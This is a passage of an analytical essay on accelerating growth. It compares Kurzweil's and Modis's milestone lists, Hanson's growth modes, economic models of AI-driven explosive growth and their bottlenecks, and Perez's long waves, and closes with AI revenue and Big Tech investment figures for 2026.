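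There is some sign that lists of milestones favor recent events. Adams counted four impossibilities that became real before he was six, in the 1840s: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. But Modis's 2012 list has no milestone between 1777 and 1900. Modis admits that the crowding of recent milestones may be a matter of perception, and recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook.

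Kurzweil replies that the trend does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked convenient events. It is a weaker answer to the concern that the compilers share a bias, since they were all looking back from about the same time.

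The lists were also less independent than they seemed. Modis (2006) explains in *The Singularity Myth* that they came from two of his own articles. He had added the dates to one list, and another consisted of his own guesses. Both lists drew heavily on the other twelve. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

Growth in world population and economic output did speed up over the long run, and those figures don't depend on anyone's choice of memorable events. They are evidence of acceleration, but the milestone chart adds little to them.

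The chart also can't supply Kurzweil's dates. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) observed that it seemed to show the Singularity as imminent, about forty years earlier than Kurzweil predicted. Kurzweil replied that extending a plot with two logarithmic scales isn't valid. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued on his site The Technium that a chart of this kind puts a singularity at the present no matter when someone draws it. The arithmetic supports him, because if every gap between events is 90% of the time left before the present, the gaps shrink to zero at the present.

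That pattern is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at the chart's right-hand edge, while Kurzweil's law is exponential. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) fits a hyperbola to Kurzweil's events that reaches infinity around 2029. He interprets that date as the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown.

### Telling acceleration from one large S-curve

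A list of milestones can still test a forecast made in advance. Modis grouped the events from his collected lists into 28 milestones, ending with the internet in 1995, and fitted two curves to them:

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

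In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that none of the first three milestones predicted by the exponential series appeared. However, that fit is exponential in the milestone's number but hyperbolic in calendar time, so the rate of milestones would have become infinite by about 2023. Kurzweil's law implies slower acceleration. The last two milestones on the list are 45 years apart. If milestones were arriving at that rate in 1995, and the rate then doubled every decade, two or three more should have arrived by the end of 2026.

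In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts one milestone, AI, which he dates to 2023. Kurzweil's law implies more than one, and the logistic forecast placed the next milestone ten years later. The shortfall from Kurzweil's law is too small to be strong evidence, especially as another compiler might add smartphones or gene editing.

The new paper puts the next milestone around 2050 and the peak of change at about the present. In 2012, Modis put the peak in the mid-1990s. Both peaks are close to the latest milestones available, which is where Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters tend to put a midpoint. The list of milestones has also changed. In the 2012 version, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago, well before the control of fire. In the 2026 version, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appears 300,000 years ago.

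Better evidence would come from a quantity measured the same way throughout. If its percentage growth rate fell steadily as the quantity rose, that would suggest an S-curve, and the size of the fall would give the ceiling. For example, if growth starts at 10% a year and has slowed to 8% when the quantity reaches 200, the same trend would bring growth to zero at 1,000, which is the ceiling. Early on, though, noise can hide the fall.

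Another test is the size of each new technology's contribution. Kurzweil's theory requires these gains to grow, whereas in Modis's model they shrink as the large S-curve nears its ceiling. Faster turnover of technologies fits both theories. Kurzweil takes it as acceleration, but lifetimes also shorten near the ceiling in Modis's model, so that products lasting a third as long as they once did suggest a technology about 87% exhausted. METR's time horizons favour Kurzweil so far, since they kept growing at least as fast after developers added training in step-by-step reasoning, though this is only one transition in one field.

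*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) argues that progress can keep accelerating only if technological capabilities grow faster than the difficulty of extending them. Capabilities can keep rising for a time even when this condition fails, because people may be putting in ever more money and labour. Kurzweil attributes part of the acceleration in computing to this growing investment, noting that the industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and human researchers can't think any faster. Kurzweil expects machines to take over the research, so the long-run acceleration he describes depends on Vinge's mechanism.

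## Growth modes of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson used economic output, rather than a list of milestones, to divide the time since the first humans into only three stages. Each stage is a growth mode, a long period in which the world economy grows at one steady exponential rate. In this scheme, even a very impressive technology starts a new stage only if it makes the whole economy grow much faster.

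Hanson set out the model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The figures below come from the May 2000 revision. A substantially newer version followed that October.

### Three exponentials

Hanson worked from 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, covering two million years. Most come from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output before modern times, so De Long inferred it from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence. The early estimates therefore track population. For the oldest dates, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, based partly on genetics, starting with about 10,000 people two million years ago.

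He gave each mode its own exponential and joined them two at a time with this formula:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a controls how they combine. When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is whichever of the two is larger, so the economy switches to the new mode almost at once. When a is close to zero, the switch takes an extremely long time.

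The economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, in which the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a), where x and y are the sizes of the old and new modes. With a = 2.4, Hanson's value for farming, the new mode's weight rises from 0.4% when it is a tenth the size of the old mode to 99.6% when it is ten times the size. With a = 0.094, his value for industry, the weight rises only from 45% to 55% over the same range.

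Hanson reads a high value as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, for example. A low value suggests that the two helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry. The fitted modes are:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Doublings of world product | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | – |
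| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | More than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The date of 2020 looks odd, since few people would say industry overtook farming that recently. Hanson admits that the date makes sense only if much of the non-farming economy counts as part of the old mode. By the weights above, industry's influence on growth rises from 10% to 90% over more than 400 years, from about 1800 to 2230.

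The model puts industry's weight in 2026 at just over a half, which implies world growth of nearly 6% a year. Actual growth has been about 3%. Official statistics and De Long's series measure output differently, so the gap isn't exact, but growth hasn't sped up as the formula implies.

### A doubling time of two weeks

To estimate the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next transition would speed up growth about as much as one of the earlier ones did. He also counted an earlier "mode", the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks, so the rest is division:

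| Earlier transition | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains to hunting | 152 times | 2.2 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson's own figure for the top row is 2.1 weeks, a difference due to rounding, and his range is 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even if the economy doubled every 2.3 weeks, it would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. He calls these suggestions "fantastic" but argues that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

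The three results agree surprisingly well, but there are only three, and one compares animal brains with human output. The calculation also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which is faster than the economy has ever grown. Starting from today's actual doubling time of about 23 years gives five to eight weeks instead.

The choice of formula affects the forecast even more. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred model. The sum splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps, so some past speed-ups are modest. The next doubling time could then be anywhere from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years.

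He estimated the date similarly, by assuming that the industrial mode would last for about as many doublings of world product as an earlier mode. In his preferred model, matching the farming mode gives 1976 and matching the hunting mode gives 1996. Both dates had passed when he revised the paper, because the industrial mode had already lasted for more doublings than either earlier mode. Matching the sixteen doublings of brain size gives 2072. Counting only the doublings of each mode's own output, instead of the whole economy's, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. A transition within a century of 2000 is a fair summary of these estimates if the two that have already proved wrong are excluded.

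Hanson also tried the models on data ending in 1900. The preferred model got the industrial doubling time almost right, at 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It also forecast that output would rise 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually rose 37-fold. He concluded that the method is better at predicting growth speeds than transition dates.

### Separate modes or one accelerating curve

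The main alternative is the hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is population or output. If B were 0, growth would be exponential. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a version for world population in 1993, and Roodman's model of world output has the same form. Kremer found that B was about 1, so the growth rate doubles when population does. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, so the growth rate rises by 46% when output doubles and tenfold when output rises 66-fold.

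At first sight, the long record looks like continuous acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that in Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Kremer also tested the idea that more people produce more ideas, using a method that didn't depend on the exact shape of a curve. If the idea is right, regions that were cut off from each other should have advanced in order of population. He ranked five such regions by population in 10,000 BCE and by technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched perfectly, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But Davidson points out that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the match.

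Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to his data. Its average error was 10%, far larger than that of his exponentials, and it reached infinity in 2004. But his preferred model was bound to fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this debate, thinks the ancient data are too poor to show which of the two accounts is right. Most population figures before modern times are educated guesses. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth. He doesn't rely on that result, since it comes from the same data.

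Whether growth seems to have accelerated well before industrialization can depend on the estimate of world output in the year 0. Suppose output grew fivefold between then and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated well before industrialization. But if output in the year 0 was twice as high as estimated, it grew only 2.5-fold by 1700, and the same calculation gives about 220-fold, which is much more plausible.

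Garfinkel finds separate growth modes at least as plausible as a gradual acceleration, because farming and industrial societies differed in so many ways, including their energy sources, schooling and institutions. But it is harder to explain why so many things would have changed together, and if they changed one at a time, growth would have sped up gradually.

Roodman replied that arguments about which curve fits better mean little until someone specifies how the errors should behave. Any curve will fit the data if an error term can absorb whatever is left over. A model becomes testable when its author specifies, for example, that the errors are independent of each other. If the actual figures then lie above the curve for a century, the curve probably has the wrong shape. In Roodman's view, neither Hanson nor Garfinkel had specified how the errors should behave. Kremer had, but without letting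 a shock in one decade affect growth in the next.

Roodman's own model does carry shocks forward, and nineteenth-century output was surprisingly high when tested against it. He therefore conceded that growth may be episodic, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce the episodes and didn't think they made an explosion less likely. If Hanson's pattern continued, a mode in which the economy doubled every two weeks would last nine doublings, or about four months. In the next mode, the economy would double every two hours or so. The modes would shorten so quickly that output would become infinite in a finite time, as in hyperbolic growth. Hanson expected the economy to reach physical limits first.

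This dispute therefore matters less for forecasting than one might expect. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly concludes that separate modes would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century. Neither curve explains why growth would speed up again after more than a century of fairly steady growth in the richest countries.

### Why AI could start a new mode

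According to Davidson, growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to a larger population. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke in the richer countries around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they got wealthier. Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous.

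If AI systems could do the work of people, including researchers, output could buy more AI systems, which would raise output further, and the feedback loop would start again. Davidson asks whether this could lead to explosive growth, which he defines as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles in 2.6 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the condition in a form that is easy to check. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when everything that money can buy more of rises by 1%. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when spending on research rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

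β + r > 1

American data suggest that r is about 0.32, which is low because new ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the work, money can buy more machines and buildings but not more people. Human labour accounts for about 0.7 of production in the calculations, which leaves a β of about 0.3. The sum of r and β is then 0.62, too low for growth to accelerate. If AI can replace human labour everywhere, β rises to about 1 and the sum to 1.32, so growth accelerates. It would accelerate even if β were only 0.7, so the result doesn't require perfect copies of factories and offices.

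One calculation assumes no new ideas. If an AI worker needs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, it would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. Growth would then pass 30% a year if people saved and reinvested about a fifth of output, which is a normal rate. If an AI worker needs ten times as much compute, it would cost $150,000, and people would have to reinvest everything they produced to grow that fast. Falling hardware prices would help, but the calculation leaves out the robots that physical work would require.

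Most of the uncertainty is about whether AI will automate enough work to cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson calls explosive growth "plausible but far from certain". In a survey he cites, every economist thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. However, the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century data and hadn't mentioned advanced AI.

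### The bottleneck objection

Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth mostly accept the loop. They argue that it will run into whatever machines still can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the most detailed version, which has four premises:

1. Production takes many different tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another.
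2. The scarcest tasks therefore limit output, even if machines do all the others for nothing.
3. Some tasks will need people for decades, such as looking after someone with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building.
4. People get better at such tasks slowly, by about 0.5% a year in their model.

It follows that automation can raise output a lot, but growth eventually falls back towards the speed at which people improve.

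How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)):

| σ | Gain from automating software (2% of GDP) | Gain from automating a third of GDP |
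| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. With that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by just under a fifth. They also estimate that all the work people could do remotely on a computer makes up roughly a third of GDP, so the example is close to what AI companies hope to automate next.

History gives the argument some support. In Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones observes that people today have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks. Nobody is 100 million times more productive as a result. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their later productivity growth would have been lost, however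 good the existing machines became. They got the rate of automation by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". With a σ of 0.1, the loss falls to 57%.

Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same formula but find that output rises 100-fold if machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost and σ is 0.5. The formula above gives a tenfold rise. Their figure is higher because they let the workers and equipment freed by automation move into the remaining tasks, which then get ten times as much of both. The same assumption would raise the gain from automating a third of the economy, at σ = 0.3, from about 19% to about 78%. Real workers wouldn't move that easily, since a good programmer may be a poor nurse, so the true gain is probably between the two estimates.

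Either gain happens only once, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. Growth would exceed 30% a year if a 100-fold rise took less than about 17 years, or if a tenfold rise took less than about nine.

The third premise is the one that could fail. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. If automation continues at the pace of American business in general, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth rises for a time and then sinks towards 0.5%. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of bottlenecks are removed.

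In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor argues that even the fastest of these scenarios is too slow. That scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will come sooner. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields. Progress in each field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

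Research also has bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. That share could be much higher in software than in cancer treatment, where researchers still have to run trials on patients. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that smarter AI researchers aren't enough to sustain an acceleration, and that AI also has to get cheaper to run so that the number of automated researchers keeps growing. Population growth once increased the number of human researchers in much the same way.

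The bottleneck argument explains well why decades of better computers did not change the rate of economic growth. It also applies to the AI systems of December 2026, which do little physical work and still leave much of the judgment to people. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if those gaps closed, because its conclusion would then depend on the last few percent of tasks, which nobody has a good way to measure in advance.

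### Looking for a small, fast sector

Hanson's model suggests that a new growth mode could be spotted early, because it should exist as a small part of the economy, already growing at about its eventual rate, well before total growth changes. He found a possible example in the industrial transition. From about 1750, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. Someone looking for the next mode in 1800 could, in principle, have noticed the growth in journals.

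Here is how a new sector would look if it started at 0.1% of the world economy and grew 2.5-fold a year while everything else grew 3%:

| Year | Sector's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| 6 | 17% | 28% |
| 8 | 55% | 83% |

The sector overtakes the rest of the economy in about eight years. In the first two years, its effect would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

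AI is now near the top row. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026, or roughly a thousandth of the world economy. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's rate at about $81 billion at the end of October, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in late November. Together that is about five times the January figure, or a doubling every four and a half months.

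This is much faster than the sector in the table, but still eight to fifteen times slower than Hanson predicted for a new mode. So if AI is starting one, either the speed-up will be smaller than his method suggests, or AI's growth still has to accelerate a great deal.

World growth of about 3% is not yet evidence against AI speeding up growth. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy and triples in a year adds only about 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Revenue also overstates a company's contribution to world output, since output counts only the value the company adds to the chips, electricity and other inputs it buys.

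Hanson warned that sectors growing much faster than the economy "almost always slow down" as the economy's size begins to limit them. Anthropic shows some signs of this. Its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but then rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, an increase of a quarter in three months, or about 2.4-fold a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports a return to an operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes a one-month surge but notes that the company warns of a possible sharp slowdown.

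You and Bye think the answer depends partly on where the revenue comes from. Some comes from more people adopting existing AI, and that source runs out as the market fills up. The rest comes from better models opening up new uses, as coding agents did from late 2025, and could continue as long as models improve. They call it very naive to expect revenue to triple every year until it matches today's world economy, which would take about six years. But the answer will be clear sooner than that. Three more years of tripling would bring AI to about 2.4% of the economy, and it would then be adding nearly five percentage points a year to world growth, more than everything else combined.

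## Technological revolutions and long waves

In Hanson's scheme, AI matters little until it changes the growth of the whole economy. Other economists, from Nikolai Kondratiev and Joseph Schumpeter to Carlota Perez, have paid more attention to investment, which changes much earlier. By that measure AI is already enormous, since five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by October 2026. People disagree, often in Perez's terms, about whether this money is funding the beginning of a new technological age or a late stage of the computer age.

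### The search for fifty-year waves

Kondratiev, a Russian economist, published his evidence for long waves in the 1920s. He removed the trend from long series of price and output figures and saw rises and falls lasting roughly half a century in what was left. As Silverberg describes in *Long Waves* (2003), Kondratiev thought gold discoveries, inventions and wars belonged to the same process as investment in infrastructure. Most economists treated them as accidents from outside the economy.

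In *Business Cycles* (1939), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed long waves mainly to innovation. In his account, an entrepreneur who succeeds with a radical innovation enjoys a temporary monopoly. Imitators follow, and the new industry grows fast enough to lift the whole economy. Profits shrink as the market fills, and growth slows until the next radical innovation. *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005) lists the objections that the economist Simon Kuznets raised in 1940: Schumpeter hadn't shown that the waves existed in anything but prices or that radical innovations came in clusters, and he hadn't convincingly explained why they would cluster.

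Statisticians have had trouble confirming that the waves exist. The result depends on how the analyst removes the trend, and a flexible enough trend curve can leave almost any long cycle in the remaining data. Spectral analysis, which measures how strongly cycles of each length show up in a series, needs at least 100 to 200 years of annual data to identify a 50-year cycle. Economists using it have generally found larger fluctuations at longer cycle lengths, but no convincing peak at 50 years or any other length.

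Innovations can also look clustered by accident. Suppose they arrive independently, at an average of one a year. In a typical century, about 37 years would have none and 26 would have two or more, so some stretches would be much busier than others. The variance of the yearly counts would equal their average, so a larger variance suggests real clustering. In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) found a larger variance in a combined list of basic innovations, but the clusters didn't come at regular intervals, and one cluster didn't set off the next. They concluded that economists who trace long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supports.

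De Groot and Franses got a different result by fitting cycles to yearly counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976. They found five simultaneous cycles, with lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The longest is close to Kondratiev's, but the 213 years of data cover only about three and a half cycles of that length, too few to test it well.

Irregular long waves are easier to defend than regular ones. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrive at random and firms have to invest in new equipment to use them. The model produces swings of about 40 to 60 years with no fixed rhythm. New transport and energy systems have also tended to replace old ones about every 50 years, though nobody has a good explanation for the interval. So long waves may well exist, but nobody can use them to predict when the next one will come.

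### Perez's five revolutions

Perez's interest in technological revolutions grew out of research on oil. In the mid-1970s she was part of a Venezuelan team studying the sudden rise in oil prices, and she found that almost every modern product used oil or electricity or contained petrochemicals. She then noticed how quickly microelectronics was getting cheaper and concluded that it would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation, as she recalls in Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025).

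Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of fast-developing technologies, together with the products and industries built on them, that is strong enough to transform the whole economy and drive a long surge of development. The cluster generally includes a cheap input that almost every industry uses, and a new infrastructure, which usually makes transport or communication faster and much cheaper. The technologies must also be closely linked, so that progress in one helps the others.

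She counts five such revolutions:

| Began | Revolution | Cheap input | New infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1770s | Machines and factories | Cotton and iron | Canals |
| 1830s | Steam and railways | Coal | National railways |
| 1870s | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Steel | Transcontinental railways, transoceanic telegraph |
| 1910s | Oil, cars and mass production | Oil | Highways |
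| 1970s | Information and communications technology | Microelectronics | Internet |

In Perez's model, a revolution starts when the industries of the previous one mature at about the same time. They run out of ways to raise productivity or find new customers, and investors start looking elsewhere. This begins the installation period, which finance leads. Investors pay for many experiments with the new technologies and for infrastructure, usually too much of it. A bubble forms and bursts. Many investors lose their money, but the canals, railways or cables remain. By this time, many people in the old industries have lost their jobs, their skills have lost value, and populist politicians are gaining support.

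The crash usually leads to a turning point, a period of recession or slow, uneven growth like the 1890s and the 1930s. The deployment period that follows depends on new institutions. Mass production, for example, needed mass consumption, and after the Second World War, strong unions, the welfare state and home ownership made blue-collar workers in rich countries secure enough to buy what the factories produced. Investment in production replaced speculation, and the result was the boom of 1950 to 1973. Perez calls this a golden age, along with the Victorian boom of 1850 to 1873 and the Belle Époque before the First World War. She thinks Schumpeter underestimated the state's role in these booms. According to Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who has discussed the model with her since 2005, installation and deployment each last 20 to 30 years.

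The evidence for this sequence is historical rather than statistical. Silverberg notes that Chris Freeman and Francisco Louçã, who drew on Perez's work for their own economic history, found the statistical evidence for long waves unsatisfactory, and he compares their scheme in part to the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages. The comparison would be a little unfair to Perez, since she offers a mechanism and Thomsen, who devised the three ages, didn't. But she has only five cases, one of them unfinished, and almost any careful historian could find a pattern in so few.

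### Why Perez puts AI in the fifth revolution

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, accepts that AI will create industries and transform or eliminate many others. But she argues that a single "revolutionary technology" can do this, whereas a technological revolution requires a cluster of linked innovations. AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors, and all three mechanise mental work. She therefore treats AI as a possible third major advance in the revolution that began with the microprocessor and continued with the internet in the 1990s.

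Carlota Perez compares AI to plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production, chemists gave industry polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber. Synthetic materials then spread into every industry from textiles to construction, but they remained a branch of the oil-based economy. They made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. Her other main example is electricity, which lit and enlarged cities and freed factories from driving every machine through belts. She places it in the age of steel because electrical equipment and long-distance cables required cheap steel.

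Perez still held this view in October 2025, when she called AI the "latest addition" to the information technology revolution. She also gave three tests for a revolution: its technologies raise productivity across the economy, the skills behind them reinforce one another, and they bring a new infrastructure that opens up markets. She thinks green technology fails the second test because being an expert in solar panels doesn't make someone an expert in wind turbines. AI passes it, but she lists AI with electronics, computers, software and the internet as part of an existing group.

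### The case for a sixth

Burnett's newsletter essay *Understanding Technological Revolutions* uses Perez's model to argue that a sixth surge is under way, with AI at its core. *The Seventh Wave*, by the analyst firm Forrester, counts waves within the technology industry, so its higher number doesn't conflict with Perez's. Altman's "Intelligence Age" also implies a new era, though he did not use Perez's terms.

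Perez's argument from dependence is weaker than it looks, because every revolution has depended on earlier ones. Microprocessors run on electricity, but nobody places them in the age of steel and electricity. Her own essay includes counterexamples. Cheap Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, during the age of steam and railways, and then became the main input of the next revolution. Computers existed in the 1950s and 1960s, during the age of mass production, before the microprocessor put them at the centre of a new revolution. AI could turn out to be like plastics or like Bessemer steel, and its need for chips doesn't show which. Perez allows for this, suggesting that a sixth revolution might combine AI with biotechnology and new materials.

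The individual parts of her definition are more helpful. The case for a sixth revolution is strong on one of them, the cheap input. Microelectronics made calculation cheap, but someone still had to write the program. An AI agent that completes a week of programming makes some of that mental work cheap too, and firms in every industry buy mental work. So far this applies mainly to software and other work whose results can be checked. If it became true of most office work and research, it would be hard to describe AI as just another use for chips.

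Infrastructure counts against calling AI a sixth revolution. A gigawatt data centre is a new kind of industrial plant, but customers reach it through the existing internet. It doesn't let manufacturers sell in places they could not reach before, as canals and railways did. A defender of the sixth revolution can reply that Perez says only that new infrastructure "usually" improves transport and communications.

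The linked industries also look familiar, since the five biggest spenders are established computing companies. A sixth revolution would need new industries around AI, perhaps in robotics, drugs or materials, and these are still at an early stage. AI has also not yet transformed the whole economy, as its revenue is only about a thousandth of world output. This is less of a problem for the view that AI is a sixth revolution, because Perez describes a revolution at the start of installation as "a small fact and a big promise".

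The timing of current AI systems is weak evidence that they begin a sixth technological revolution, because the argument relies on regular spacing, the part of long-wave theory with the least statistical support. Perez's revolutions began 60, 40, 40 and 60 years apart, so the sixth would be due between the 2010s and the 2030s, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

For now AI fits the fifth revolution better, mainly because of its infrastructure and the companies building it. The argument for a sixth depends on a cheap input that could become much more important within a few years.

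### What the two readings predict

| | AI is part of the fifth revolution | AI begins a sixth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | Speculation ends in a crash, then steadier investment in production takes over | Finance leads for 20 to 30 years, with the main bubble toward the end |
| Institutions | Governments should already be directing the technology toward wider benefits | Governments first make room for experiments and protect people who lose their jobs |
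| Timing | A golden age could begin soon after a crash and reforms | Counting from 2022, deployment begins between about 2042 and 2052 |

The difference matters to lawmakers. Battelle, in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?*, sides with Perez and worries that talk of a new age helps technology leaders argue for deregulation. In Perez's account, the state does tend to step back early in a revolution, but she doesn't approve of everything that happened as a result. She thinks governments should have protected the victims of the computer revolution from the start, so even a sixth revolution would be a poor reason to leave everything to the market.

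daily.dev's *AI could be the end of the digital wave* (2026) summarises another reading of Perez's model, in which AI belongs to late deployment, refining the computer economy much as lean production refined mass production. The evidence includes the collapse in startup funding in 2022, AI breakthroughs from rich incumbents, and the saturation of most markets that digital platforms can enter. The point about incumbents is doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic both began as new organisations. And if computing really has filled its markets, that is also the condition in which Perez expects a new revolution to start.

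### The investment record

In late October 2026, Bloomberg calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend about $1.3 trillion on leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases, according to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta had committed over $800 billion, a little less than half of it for data-centre leases that had not yet started, with payments spread over as long as 30 years.

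This total is only a rough guide to spending on AI, because it includes some consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon but leaves out existing leases and debt. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a separate Morgan Stanley estimate for seven companies, which also comes to roughly $3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases that do.

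Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft since 2023 had reached $1.1 trillion by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) that five companies could spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 alone, and that fears about this spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100 in late October.

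Even these companies can no longer cover the cost from their operations. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Meta's had already fallen 91% in the year to the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Oracle expects its free cash flow to be positive again only in 2028, with help from supplier financing and advance payments by customers. Some of the money also moves between companies that do business with each other. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* cites a finding that the chipmaker Nvidia has backed nearly a third of the AI startups founded since 2023 that are now worth over $1 billion.

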